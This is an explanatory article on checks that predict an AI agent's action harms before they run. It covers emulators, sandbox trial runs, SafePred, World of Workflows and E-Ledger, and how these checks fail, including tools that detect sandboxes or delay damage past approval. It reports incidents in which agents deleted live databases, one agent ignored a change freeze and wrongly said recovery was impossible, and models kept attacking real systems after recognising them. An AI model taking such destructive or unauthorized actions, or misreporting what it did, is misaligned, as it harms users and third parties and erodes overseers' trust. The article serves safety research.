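# Why simulating an action's harms before acting fails when an agent's model of the world is wrong

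## How an agent checks an action before taking it

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by acting on an environment, such as a web browser, a company's software or the objects in a kitchen, and reading the result of each action. Most current agents run on a large language model, which takes in the task and the results so far and writes out the next action. Some actions are hard to undo, so developers often add a check on proposed actions before they run. The simplest checks are based on the action alone, such as a rule that forbids any command that erases a disk. A fuller check predicts what the action would do, judges whether the result would be harmful, and allows or blocks the action accordingly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) call these fuller checks predictive safety guardrails and test whether they make agents safer in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM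 Agents Safer*.

The prediction comes from a world model, which is whatever the agent uses to predict how its environment will change after an action. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), defines the usual terms. The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. An agent rarely sees all of it. It sees an observation, such as a screen or a line of output, and has to infer the rest from its past observations and actions. The hidden state is the part of the state that the observations do not show, along with any unseen rules for how the state changes.

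In an invented example, a manager asks an office agent to delete the unused accounts from a company's system. The agent can list every account's name and last login date, and it can delete an account with one command. It finds forty accounts that nobody has used to log in for ninety days, including one named finance-02. The list does not show what else in the company relies on an account.

### The six steps

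A full check of the command that deletes finance-02 would go as follows.

1. Estimate the present state. The agent turns its history into a best guess at how things stand, including whether anybody still uses the account.
2. Predict the next state, or the next several. Deletion removes the login, and perhaps files and scheduled jobs along with it.
3. Include other people's responses. The owner may call the help desk, or an administrator may restore the account from a backup.
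4. Judge the result. Some of the predicted states are harmful and others are merely different.
5. Put a probability on harm, given that the forecast usually allows for more than one outcome.
6. Allow or block the action. The rule that turns the forecast into permission or a block is the gate.

The notation is short. Write *s* for the estimated present state, *a* for the proposed action and *s′* for a possible next state. The world model gives each next state a probability, *W*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). A second function, *H*(*s′*), gives the chance that a state counts as harmful. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, combine two such quantities into an estimated probability of harm by multiplying them for each next state and adding up the results:

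*p̂*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *W*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *H*(*s′*), summed over all *s′*

The gate allows the action if the estimate *p̂* is at most a threshold *C* and blocks it otherwise. Other people's responses help determine which *s′* results, so *W* has to account for them and they have no separate symbol.

Suppose the world model *W* gives a 90% chance that nothing relies on the account finance-02, an 8% chance that an employee on leave loses a mailbox, and a 2% chance that the monthly payment run fails. If these outcomes count as harm with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively, then the estimated probability of harm, *p̂*, is 0.04 + 0.02, or 0.06. A gate with a threshold of 0.05 blocks the deletion, and one with a threshold of 0.10 allows it. Now suppose the payment run does depend on the account. The true probability of harm is then 1, but the formula still gives 0.06 because the calculation doesn't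 compare *W* with the real system.

Working systems tend to merge these steps. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme for describing them, a single call to a language model returns a verdict (risky or not), a list of the safety rules the action would break, and a reason. The gate acts on that output, which often includes no probability. Gates also differ between systems. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate with three outputs: pass, block, and a "hold" that interrupts the agent when the evidence is weak or when risk has built up over many steps.

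### Where the forecast comes from

The easiest source of a forecast is the agent's own reasoning. Before acting, the language model writes out what it expects to happen and then reconsiders the action. RAP, a planning method from 2023, does this systematically. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes RAP as using one language model to generate possible future states and evaluate candidate actions, while a search procedure gradually builds the results into a tree. Such a forecast can draw on the model's training and everything in the agent's history, but not on facts about the company's system that no observation has revealed. And if a false belief about finance-02 led the model to propose the deletion, the same belief will probably shape its forecast of the deletion's effects.

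A separate emulator removes some of that dependence. An emulator is a language model that stands in for the environment and predicts its response to an action. Developers can give it material that the agent lacks, such as records of earlier sessions, or train a model specially for the role, as *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) does for seven kinds of agent environment. An early example is ToolEmu (2023), which uses a language model to emulate tool calls and find an agent's risky actions (Wu, Chen and colleagues, *Shall We Approve?*, 2026).

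An emulator predicts the next observation, which can leave out the part that matters. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of deleting a file. The command may print nothing, so an emulator that returns a blank line has predicted the observation perfectly, but the state has changed and a later attempt to open the file should fail. The paper's emulator therefore keeps an explicit record of the state alongside the text it returns. That record is still inferred, because an emulator has no connection to the live system. If a company's scheduled jobs appear in none of the emulator's materials, its predictions about them are only guesses.

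In a trial run, the check measures an action's effects instead of guessing them. It runs the action in a copy of the real system, or in the system itself after saving a snapshot. Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system of this kind for agents that write software. When the agent proposes a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), Caper saves a snapshot of the closed-off container where the agent works. It then runs the command there with the network switched off and records file changes, attempted connections, and any reads of passwords or keys. A language model, called the approver, compares a short report of these effects with what the user asked for. If the approver accepts the command, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

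An agent has reason to check a command before running it because the command's text may not determine its effect. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants old build files removed, and the agent proposes a standard clean-up command. What the command deletes depends on a project file. In one workspace it removes the build files, and in another it removes the source code and its entire history. To measure the difference, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command starts a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command. They then varied what the same approver could read.

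| What the approver reads | Dangerous tasks that end in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| The dialogue and the command | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a language model's forecast of the effects | 3.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The forecast prevented about as much harm as the trial run did. The gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is four tasks out of 102, with one run per task, which is too little evidence to rank the two. They differed much more in false alarms, which are harmless actions that the check blocks. The model that made the forecasts could read scripts but not compiled programs, and the approver, given those forecasts, blocked every harmless compiled program. Much of the safety in the third row seems to have come from general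 suspicion. The test favours trial runs because all of the harm happens immediately and inside the container, where a recording can catch it.

Caper observes only one execution, and a tool whose behaviour depends on the date or on chance may act differently the next time. A hostile tool could also detect the sandbox or delay its damage until after approval. Effects outside the container are even harder to check. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a fast snapshot system for agents that rolls back only the state inside the sandbox. Undoing a write to a remote database requires cooperation from the service that runs the database. *Planarian* (2026) proposes snapshots that cover local and remote state together, which would come closer to what the account example needs. However, even a perfect copy of the company's system would not include its employees, so a trial deletion would not reveal who would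 return from leave to find the mailbox gone.

### SafePred, a check built on forecasts

SafePred (Chen et al., February 2026) combines most of the six steps in one working system. It guards computer-using agents, which operate a desktop or website by clicking and typing. In the example that motivated it, an agent gets a software project running by changing the version of Python that the computer's own services depend on. The change breaks the system's package manager, and the repair may require reinstalling the operating system. A check based only on the current screen would probably have allowed the change.

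At each step, SafePred uses a language model as its world model and gives it six inputs: a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, a set of safety policies, the most recent steps (at most seven in the experiments) and the agent's current plan. To produce the policies, another language-model pass extracts rules from safety documents and merges duplicates. The designers also add one general policy, that every action should serve the task.

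The world model produces two forecasts in ordinary prose. The short-term forecast describes what will change on the screen: which windows open, what text appears, whether a file is saved. The long-term forecast describes the action's likely effect on the whole task, such as whether it moves the task forward, creates an irreversible obstacle, or leads away from the goal. It does not list later states one by one, because Chen and colleagues consider step-by-step simulation unreliable in an environment that can change or turn hostile at any point. The published prompt includes no question about how other people will respond.

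The same model then lists the policies the action would violate, and a fixed rule converts the list into a risk score. SafePred compares the score with a threshold, as the gate above compares *p̂* with *C*, but the score is not a probability. In the four cases the paper prints in full, the threshold was 0.7, every blocked action scored 0.8, and every permitted action scored 0.0. An action that would violate two policies got the same 0.8 as an action that would violate one.

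When SafePred blocks an action, the agent must think again, using written guidance on what was wrong and what to try instead. The agent also uses this guidance to revise its plan, so the warning affects later steps too. In one published example, the agent was about to run a script with administrator rights. The world model predicted that the agent would type the literal word "password" at the prompt, that the login would fail, and that the made-up credential might end up in a log. SafePred blocked the action and advised leaving the prompt to the user, and the agent waited. In another example, the agent kept opening the same bookmark dialog. This also received a risk score of 0.8, although the loop threatened only the task. SafePred therefore treats lack of progress as a risk, which may be partly why the check improved task success as well as safety.

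Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, SafePred raised compliance (the share of tasks without a policy violation, as judged by a language model) from 87% to 99%, and the share of tasks completed from 22% to 35%. On WASP, where web pages contain planted instructions meant to hijack the agent, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and completion from 63.1% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, a rival check that judges only the present state, reached about 93% compliance on both. On OS-Harm, SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens (units of text) processed and tripled the average running time.

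The evidence on delayed harm, which is the reason for having a long-term forecast, is much more limited and comes from 44 OS-Harm tasks. The unguarded agent already complied with the policies in 41 of them, and SafePred raised that to all 44. With a plain safety instruction in its prompt, the agent also complied in all 44 but completed just one task. The paper reports a 35% completion rate for SafePred on these tasks, but that is the figure for OS-Harm as a whole. Its other totals imply that SafePred completed 11 of the 44 tasks, or 25%, compared with 10 for the unguarded agent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations and represent delayed or cumulative harm poorly.

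Lin and colleagues, who were promoting a competing system, got far worse results from SafePred. On four sets of recorded agent sessions, it flagged between 14.7% and 37.5% of the unsafe sessions, and each call took 7 to 19 seconds. Several of their benchmarks consist of tool calls, whereas SafePred's designers had tested it on desktop and web tasks. Flagging recorded sessions is also different from steering a live agent. Still, the gap is too wide to treat the 97–99% compliance figures as SafePred's general rate of detecting danger.

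Chen and colleagues report that SafePred's main failure arises when hostile text appears on the screen and the world model treats it as a generic warning, without separating a real danger from harmless context. They trace this to vague policies, because if the rules do not make clear what counts as harm, an accurate forecast of the next state is not enough to decide whether to block the action. They add that overly optimistic forecasts will let long-term harm through, while overcautious ones will stop useful work. In their experiments, SafePred often classed reasonable exploration as high risk when it used open-weight models that had no special training as world models.

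## Acting on a wrong picture of the present state

Every forecast starts from an estimate of the present state. If that estimate is wrong, the forecast can be wrong even when the agent knows exactly how its actions change the environment. The earlier calculation for finance-02 attributed all the doubt to the world model, but most of that doubt is about the present, because the payment run either already depends on the account or does not. Suppose the agent knows that deleting an account stops the payments if the payment run depends on it and does no harm otherwise. To predict what deleting finance-02 will do, the agent still has to know whether the payment run depends on that account.

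### Belief and observation

A partially observable environment is one that has a hidden state. The agent has to work from a belief, which in this field means a probability for each state that the environment might be in. Write *b*(*s*) for the probability that the agent gives to state *s*. The estimated probability of harm becomes an average over the possible present states:

*p̂*(*b*, *a*) = Σ *b*(*s*) × *p̂*(*s*, *a*), summed over all *s*

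If the agent thinks there is a 2% chance that the payment run depends on finance-02, it estimates the harm of deleting the account as 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0, or 0.02. A gate with a threshold of 0.05 allows the deletion. Improving the world model would not change that estimate, even if the payment run does depend on the account.

A new observation changes the agent's belief only if it is more likely in one state than in the other. Suppose the payment run signs in with a stored key that the login record doesn't count. The last login date is then old whether or not the run uses the account, so rereading it leaves the belief at 2%. A search of the scheduled jobs is more useful. If it finds nine out of ten real dependencies and never reports a false one, a hit raises the belief to 100% and an empty result lowers it to about 0.2%. The message "account deleted" is as uninformative as the login date,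 since the system prints it whether or not the run uses the account.

Language-model agents seldom store these probabilities anywhere. Their beliefs are implicit in what they write and do, which makes errors harder to find. Such errors arise in at least four ways, and the remedies differ:

- The interface never shows the fact. If no command lists the jobs that use an account, more careful reading won't help. Somebody has to give the agent wider access, or the agent has to find out by experiment.
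- The agent could have looked the fact up but did not. The list of jobs was one query away.
- The fact changed after the agent looked. The agent reads the account list at nine, the finance department starts using finance-02 at ten, and the agent deletes it at eleven. Reading again just before the deletion would shorten the gap without closing it.
- The agent is mistaken about which system it is in. It takes the live system for a test copy, or a real company for a simulated one, and so misjudges what everything it has read implies.

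### World of Workflows

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope when the interface hides much of what their actions do. The test environment is a free developer version of ServiceNow, a commercial platform that companies use to manage equipment, user records and support requests. It is filled with mock data and contains more than 4,000 business rules, which make immediate changes to the database, and 55 active workflows, longer automatic procedures that start when certain conditions hold. An agent acts through 108 tools, such as one that creates a user, and cannot see the workflows.

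In the paper's formal description, the present state and the action together determine the next state. An agent that knew the whole database and every rule could therefore predict every effect of an action, so any uncertainty comes from what an agent cannot see.

Two workflows in the paper show how this causes problems. The first starts when someone assigns an asset, such as a laptop, to a user. If the user now has more than three assets, the workflow lowers their clearance level by one. The second starts when a user's clearance level changes, and it removes any assets that require more clearance than the user now has. The agent must assign assets D and E to User X. Both require exactly User X's current clearance, so both assignments look permissible.

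The table works through the example with invented numbers. User X starts with clearance 3 and three assets. Assets A and B require clearance 2, and C, D and E require clearance 3.

| Action | Tool response | State the agent would infer | State of the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | Clearance 3; assets A, B, C | Clearance 3; assets A, B, C |
| Assign D | Success | Clearance 3; assets A, B, C, D | Clearance 2; assets A, B |
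| Assign E | Success | Clearance 3; assets A, B, C, D, E | Clearance 2; assets A, B, E |

The first assignment caused User X to lose both asset C and D itself. The second gave User X an asset above the user's clearance, which the benchmark's policies forbid. Both success messages were accurate, because the tool did make each assignment, but neither included what happened next. The agent could not have foreseen the drop in clearance without knowing the workflow, but if it had checked User X's record again afterward, it might have seen the drop in time to avoid assigning E.

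The benchmark has 234 tasks of four kinds. In 50 of them, a model reads a finished record of actions and has to name the broken constraint and the action responsible. In another 50, an agent has to complete a job of about 13 actions while obeying constraints, for example that no user may have more than three active incidents. In 67, a model has to predict the database changes that a series of actions will cause, and in the other 67 it has to predict the actions that caused a given series of changes. Domain experts wrote ten constraints and deliberately designed action sequences that would set off hidden workflows, so the scores don't measure how often agents would break a rule in ordinary office work.

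Gupta and colleagues ran the 50 jobs under two conditions. In one, the agent saw only the tool responses. In the other, it also received a log of the resulting database changes, which gave the table, field, old value and new value for each. The log left out some back-end system tables but included changes made by hidden workflows.

| Model | Goal reached, responses only | Goal reached with no constraint broken, responses only | Goal reached, with logs | Goal reached with no constraint broken, with logs |
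|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

These are models from late 2025, and 2% is a single task. Still, with logs, all four models succeeded more often without breaking a constraint, with rates rising from 2–8% to 14–30%. But the logs did little to reduce unsafe completions. Subtracting the columns gives the share of tasks in which agents reached the goal but broke a constraint, which was 18–32% without logs and 18–28% with them.

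### Why the logs were not enough

This is probably partly because the agent receives the log after acting, when it can correct its belief before the next step but can no longer prevent the violation. The agent could still repair the damage, but Gupta and colleagues found that agents generally did not try to reverse violations.

The agents also had trouble turning a log into an up-to-date picture. One sample log, for an update to a single support incident, lists 88 database changes. Over a long job, the agents lost track of the current values for users and incidents. Sometimes a workflow undid a completed step and the agent kept treating it as done. The same weakness appeared when models only had to find violations in a finished record. They succeeded in 24–42% of cases with logs and 4–6% without. They did very well when the record contained one violation and much worse when it contained several,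 possibly because the records with several averaged 109,000 tokens, about twice the length of the others.

The logs record what changed but not the rule that caused the change. An agent that sees User X's clearance fall after a fourth asset still has to infer that having four assets caused the drop, then apply that rule to the next user. Some jobs could not be finished without breaking a constraint, and no model recognized them, even though the prompt told the agents to report such cases.

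Predicting the changes in advance, which a pre-action check requires, was harder still. Gupta and colleagues compared the list of changes each model predicted with the list of changes that occurred, dividing the number of entries on both lists by the number on either. The average score was 18–22%, and the models predicted the complete list correctly in only 5–9% of cases. The paper concludes that language models are not simulating the system at all, but this test cannot show that, because the models had descriptions of the tables and tools and some examples, but not the workflows, and could not have deduced arbitrary company rules from what they were given.

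Companies often cannot supply full logs because logging is costly and slow, and because reading the logs may require special access. Gupta and colleagues therefore suggest that agents learn the hidden rules by trying actions and watching what happens.

### E-Ledger and WorldAbduct

Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built such a system, called E-Ledger, in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*. E-Ledger is a harness, meaning the software around a language model that manages its memory, tools and checks. It keeps a "world ledger" with two parts. One stores hidden rules, all in the form "this action, under these conditions, causes this change." The other stores current facts about the users, assets and other records that matter to the task, along with the evidence for each fact.

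Before each step, one language-model agent proposes an action and predicts its effects. A second agent takes from the ledger the facts needed to check the action against company policy. An ordinary program, compiled from the written policy, then makes one of four decisions. "Execute" lets the action run, and "block" rejects an action that breaks the policy. "Query" and "probe" both mean that the agent must gather more evidence before the program can approve the action. After an action runs, a third agent updates the ledger from the tool's response, with instructions to treat any field missing from the response as unknown rather than unchanged.

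The language model cannot override the policy program, but the program depends on the facts it receives. If the ledger still lists User X's clearance as 3, the program will approve assigning asset E. The ledger's store of hidden rules starts out empty, and the WorldAbduct procedure fills it.

The name refers to abduction, reasoning from an effect back to its likely cause. After a practice task, a language model looks for signs of a rule it doesn't know. These include a prediction that the tool's response contradicted, a policy-relevant field that seems to have changed for no visible reason, an action that the policy program refused, and a failure that the benchmark's evaluator reported. The model then proposes a rule, and another agent tests it in a fresh sandbox, with up to 50 actions and three revisions. Only rules that pass go into the ledger.

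In one practice task, the agent had to register six pieces of equipment at stated prices, starting with a server at $10,500. Every tool call succeeded, but none of the responses included a price. The evaluator then reported that the database listed the server at $12,575. It stopped at that first error, so it never checked the other five items, which all cost $9,000 or less. WorldAbduct assumed those five prices were correct because the evaluator had reported no errors in them, and guessed that the system raises prices above $10,000. An agent makes the same mistake when it takes a success message as proof that nothing else changed.

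The experiments corrected it. The testing agent created new items and read back their stored prices. An item entered at $9,000 was stored at $10,850, and one entered at $10,000 was stored at $12,000, so there was no $10,000 threshold. The results fitted a single formula:

stored price = 1.15 × entered price + $500

Further tests on several products, at prices from $5,000 to $20,000, were consistent with it. The agent also found that the system does not change a price that is corrected after the item is created. The new ledger entry contained the formula and a recommendation to reread each price after creating an item and correct it if necessary.

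Gao and colleagues tested the system on World of Workflows with four language models, using 20 tasks held back from training. The table gives the share of tasks completed without breaking a policy. Correctly refusing an impossible task counts as completing it.

| Model | Plain agent | E-Ledger without learned rules | E-Ledger with WorldAbduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35% | 35% | 65% |
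| Kimi K3 | 20% | 25% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 35% | 30% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25% | 50% | 80% |

For three of the four models, a strict policy check and a careful record of the state made almost no difference to safe completion until the ledger also contained the hidden rules. Removing parts of the finished system, with GLM as the language model, gave a similar result. Safe completion fell from 75% to 40% without the learned rules, to 65% without the record of current facts, and to 70% without the policy program. Testing the rules before storing them also seems to have mattered, since safe completion fell to 65% when untested guesses were stored. But there were only 20 tasks, so a difference of ten points is two tasks.

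Gao and colleagues compared all 54 stored rules with the benchmark's actual workflows and judged 49 fully correct. The other five had the right mechanism but conditions that were too broad or too narrow.

The method has not yet been tested on an unfamiliar system. Each test task was a variant of a type that also appeared in training, so both involved the same hidden workflows. During training, the agents could inspect the back-end database, they received the evaluator's reports of failures, and their experiments in the sandbox did no damage. A worked example in one prompt also closely resembles a hidden workflow in which changing an author's department flags that author's articles. Gao and colleagues ran each configuration once. WorldAbduct beat the strongest rival method by 5 to 15 points, or one to three tasks, and its running cost per task was roughly two to five times that of the plain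 agent.

The office agent would have a harder time with finance-02. Unless it had a copy of the company's system that included the payment run, it would have to experiment on the live system, which might cause the harm the check is meant to prevent.

### Incidents with live systems

In a benchmark, researchers can compare the agent's picture of the present state with the true state. After a real incident, much of the evidence about that picture is the agent's own explanation. A language model writes this explanation on request, and it may not describe what led to the action. The best-documented cases have other records that show where the mistake came from.

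The engineer Alexey Grigorev describes one such case, from February 2026, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on his blog, alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code, a coding agent, to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform relies on a state file that lists the infrastructure it manages. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of his existing systems and began to create duplicates. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

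While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new laptop so that the agent could compare the two sets of systems. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. It then decided to finish the clean-up with Terraform's destroy command, reasoning that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. That reasoning would have been sound before the replacement, but the state file now listed the live systems of a course platform. The command deleted them, along with 2.5 years of student work. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but by Grigorev's account, the command targeted the live systems because the agent had later replaced the state file. The agent had thus changed the relevant fact itself after forming its plan.

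An agent can also lose track of the state after a single failed command. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes a report that Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, failed to create a folder in July 2025 and then moved a user's files as if the folder existed, overwriting all but one of them.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. It had been working in the staging environment, a separate area for testing changes, and tried to solve a problem there by deleting a storage volume. According to Tom's Hardware, when the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so they offered no protection.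 If the agent's explanation is right, it was mistaken about which system its command would affect and had skipped the check that could have revealed the mistake.

The best-known case is less clear. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, although he had ordered a freeze on all changes. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database. This is consistent with the agent confusing live data with test data, but Masad did not say what the agent had taken the database to be.

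The agent was more clearly wrong when it told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, as SFist (2025) reports. The blogger Jack Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got his data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own introductory guide said a rollback also reverses database changes, so the agent could have looked this up. Grigorev made the opposite mistake when he assumed that his backups would survive the loss of the database. The command that deleted the database also deleted every snapshot he could see, and he depended on Amazon's support staff to find another. Whether a harm is reversible depends on the present state, so a check based on wrong facts about that state can make the harm seem more or less reversible than it is.

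Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that were wrong about their whole environment. As an exercise, the company asked its Claude models to find a hidden piece of information on another machine, and told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor, they did have internet access. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, models gained unauthorized access to real systems, affecting three organizations in total.

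One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, predicted the harm correctly. Early in its run, it noted that if this were the real internet, publishing a harmful software package would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, because it did not recognize the genuine authorities that vouched for the security of its connections and took the date, 2026, as proof of staging. It published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. When automated scanners began installing it, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

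The model could predict consequences soundly and recognized the harm, but it assigned almost no probability to the state it was actually in. Suppose publishing is certain to do harm on the real internet and harmless in a simulation. A gate with a harm threshold of 0.05 would then permit publishing only if the model assigned a probability of at most 5% to being on the real internet. Further observations did little to correct the model's belief, because a convincing simulation would produce many of the same ones. Anthropic similarly notes that such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that the target is real.

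The other two models eventually realized that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in all four of its runs and continued each time, reasoning in two of them that the real company must be part of the exercise. An internal research model noticed that the machine it had entered belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the judgement, considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It says it is discussing an outside review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and warns against reading too much into a comparison of three isolated incidents. Even so, the four Opus runs show that an agent can correct its picture of the present state and still continue.

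## Effects that the model leaves out

An agent that knows the current state exactly can still mispredict what an action will do, because its world model leaves out one of the action's effects. Researchers have met this difficulty since the late 1960s, when they began trying to describe actions in formal logic so that a program could work out the next state from the present one. They wrote a state as a list of properties that can change, such as "the light is on", and added rules for how each action changes them. Three well-known problems with such rules are the frame problem, the ramification problem and the qualification problem, and each causes a different kind of prediction error.

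### Three classical problems

The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is how to state what an action leaves unchanged. Murray Shanahan gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Suppose a model has two rules, that painting an object gives it the colour of the paint and that moving an object changes its position. Somebody paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The object should now be blue and in the garden, but its colour doesn't follow from the rules, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The designer can add a statement that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another that painting it doesn't change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a world with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N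 of these statements. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, the designer would need nearly 100,000.

A forecast with this fault includes a change that won't happen, or drops a fact that is still true. The office agent might wrongly predict that deleting finance-02 will also close the other finance accounts, and so block a harmless deletion. Or it might forget, a few steps into its plan, that the monthly payments go out tonight.

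The ramification problem, which dates from work by Finger in 1987, is how to derive an action's indirect effects without listing each one. *On Action Theory Change* (Varzinczak, 2014) gives the example of an agent that buys coffee from a machine. The agent knows that buying gets it a coffee and that coffee is hot, so it should be able to conclude that it will hold a hot drink, even though nobody listed heat among the effects of buying. A forecast that fails here includes only the direct effect. It predicts that the login finance-02 will disappear but leaves out the payment run that needed it. The hidden workflows in World of Workflows caused indirect effects of this kind. For a check on harm, this is probably the most serious of the three errors, because the direct effect is usually the one that somebody asked for.

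In 1977, McCarthy described the qualification problem, which is the problem of listing everything that could stop an action from working. In Varzinczak's example, the designer assumes that an agent with a token can buy coffee, but the agent's arm rusts and sticks. The agent therefore predicts a success that doesn't happen. In such cases, the damage tends to come from the next step. Suppose the office agent plans to copy a mailbox to an archive and then delete the account. If the archive is full, the copy fails, and the deletion destroys the only version. The reported Gemini CLI incident followed much the same pattern.

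### The Yale shooting problem

The obvious way to avoid writing 100,000 statements about what doesn't change is to assume by default that a property stays as it is unless there is a reason for it to change. Shanahan calls this the common sense law of inertia. McCarthy made it precise by treating every change as an exception and preferring one history to another if the first's exceptions are a proper subset of the second's.

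Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, then at Yale, found a simple story in which this rule fails. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) describes it. A person is alive. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots. The designer has specified that loading makes the gun loaded and that shooting kills the person if the gun is loaded. In the history that everybody expects, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the person dies. Apart from the loading, the only exception to inertia in that history is the person's death.

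In a second history, the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait, the shot does nothing, and the person lives. This history also contains one exception, that the gun stops being loaded. Neither history's set of exceptions contains the other's, so the default gives no basis for choosing between them. A pre-action check built on this default could not conclude that firing a loaded gun at somebody would kill them, because it would have to allow for the gun unloading itself, which nobody had any reason to expect.

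One repair, proposed by Shoham in 1988, is to prefer histories in which changes come as late as possible. This gives the right answer here, since the death comes after the wait. Other researchers then found stories for which this rule gives the wrong answer.

### Reiter's successor state axiom

Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991 dispenses with ranking histories. For each property, the designer writes a single axiom that covers every way in which the property can become true and every way in which it can stop being true. Reiter called it a successor state axiom, and its general form is:

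*P*(do(*x*, *s*)) ↔ *γ*(*x*, *s*)

Here *s* is a situation, *x* is any action, and do(*x*, *s*) is the situation that results from doing *x* in *s*. The symbol ↔ means "if and only if", and *γ* is a condition that depends only on the action and the situation before it. In practice, the condition is that the action makes *P* true, or that *P* was true already and the action doesn't make it false. For the gun, assuming that it holds one shot, the axiom would be:

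Loaded(do(*x*, *s*)) ↔ *x* = Load, or (Loaded(*s*) and *x* ≠ Shoot)

After any action, the gun is loaded if the action was loading it, or if it was loaded before and the action was not firing it. Waiting is not firing, so a gun that is loaded before the wait is loaded after it. The history in which the gun unloads itself contradicts this axiom, and the person dies, as expected. The designer doesn't have to write anything about waiting, because one axiom per property covers all the actions. The description therefore grows roughly with the number of properties instead of the number of properties times the number of actions.

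Thielscher (1999) points out in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* that these axioms solve the problem of writing down the unchanged facts but not the problem of inferring them. A program may still have to carry each unchanged fact forward through every step of a plan.

Logic can handle indirect effects in a similar way. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues discuss an example in which a room has two switches, and the light is on only when both are up or both are down. The rule for flipping a switch covers only that switch. A separate law connects the switches to the light, and the program applies it after each action. If the designer adds a third thing that depends on the light, they add one more law and leave the switch rules unchanged.

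All of this rests on the words "only if". As Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues note, a successor state axiom assumes complete information about what can change a property. Suppose an engineer at the office agent's company believes that the payment run signs in with an account called payroll-01, and writes:

Running(do(*x*, *s*)) ↔ *x* = Repair, or (Running(*s*) and *x* ≠ Delete(payroll-01))

The payment run also needs finance-02, but the engineer doesn't know this, so deleting finance-02 is not on the list of things that stop the run. The agent can therefore use the axiom to prove that the run will still work after somebody deletes finance-02. This is worse than having no rule about the payment run, because without a rule a careful gate could treat the effect as unknown, while the incomplete rule makes it certain of a wrong answer. In a game with fixed rules, the designer can list every action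 and every cause, so a proof of this kind is as good as a forecast can be, but such a complete list is seldom possible for a company's computer system.

The qualification problem is harder still, because no finite list seems long enough. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues think it reflects the gap between a physical situation and any description of it, which has to leave things out, and they doubt that it is a problem of notation. For instance, few people describing a light switch would think to write that it fails if a war has cut the power line to the house. Varzinczak does not assume a solution and studies how an agent should repair its rules after a surprise. His agent meets three surprises: the coffee machine runs out of cups and pours the coffee over the shelf, the machine breaks down just after another customer's purchase, and a blackout makes a valid token useless. The agent can amend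 its rules each time, but it learns of each gap only when something goes wrong. That is tolerable when the harm is spilled coffee, but not when the agent has deleted something that nobody can restore.

### The dispute over relevance

Shanahan considers the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". Several workable solutions exist, and researchers who use logic no longer consider it a serious obstacle. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor used the name for a wider problem, which they think these solutions do not address. Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs can update them when it acts to keep them "roughly faithful to the world". Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to reconsider.

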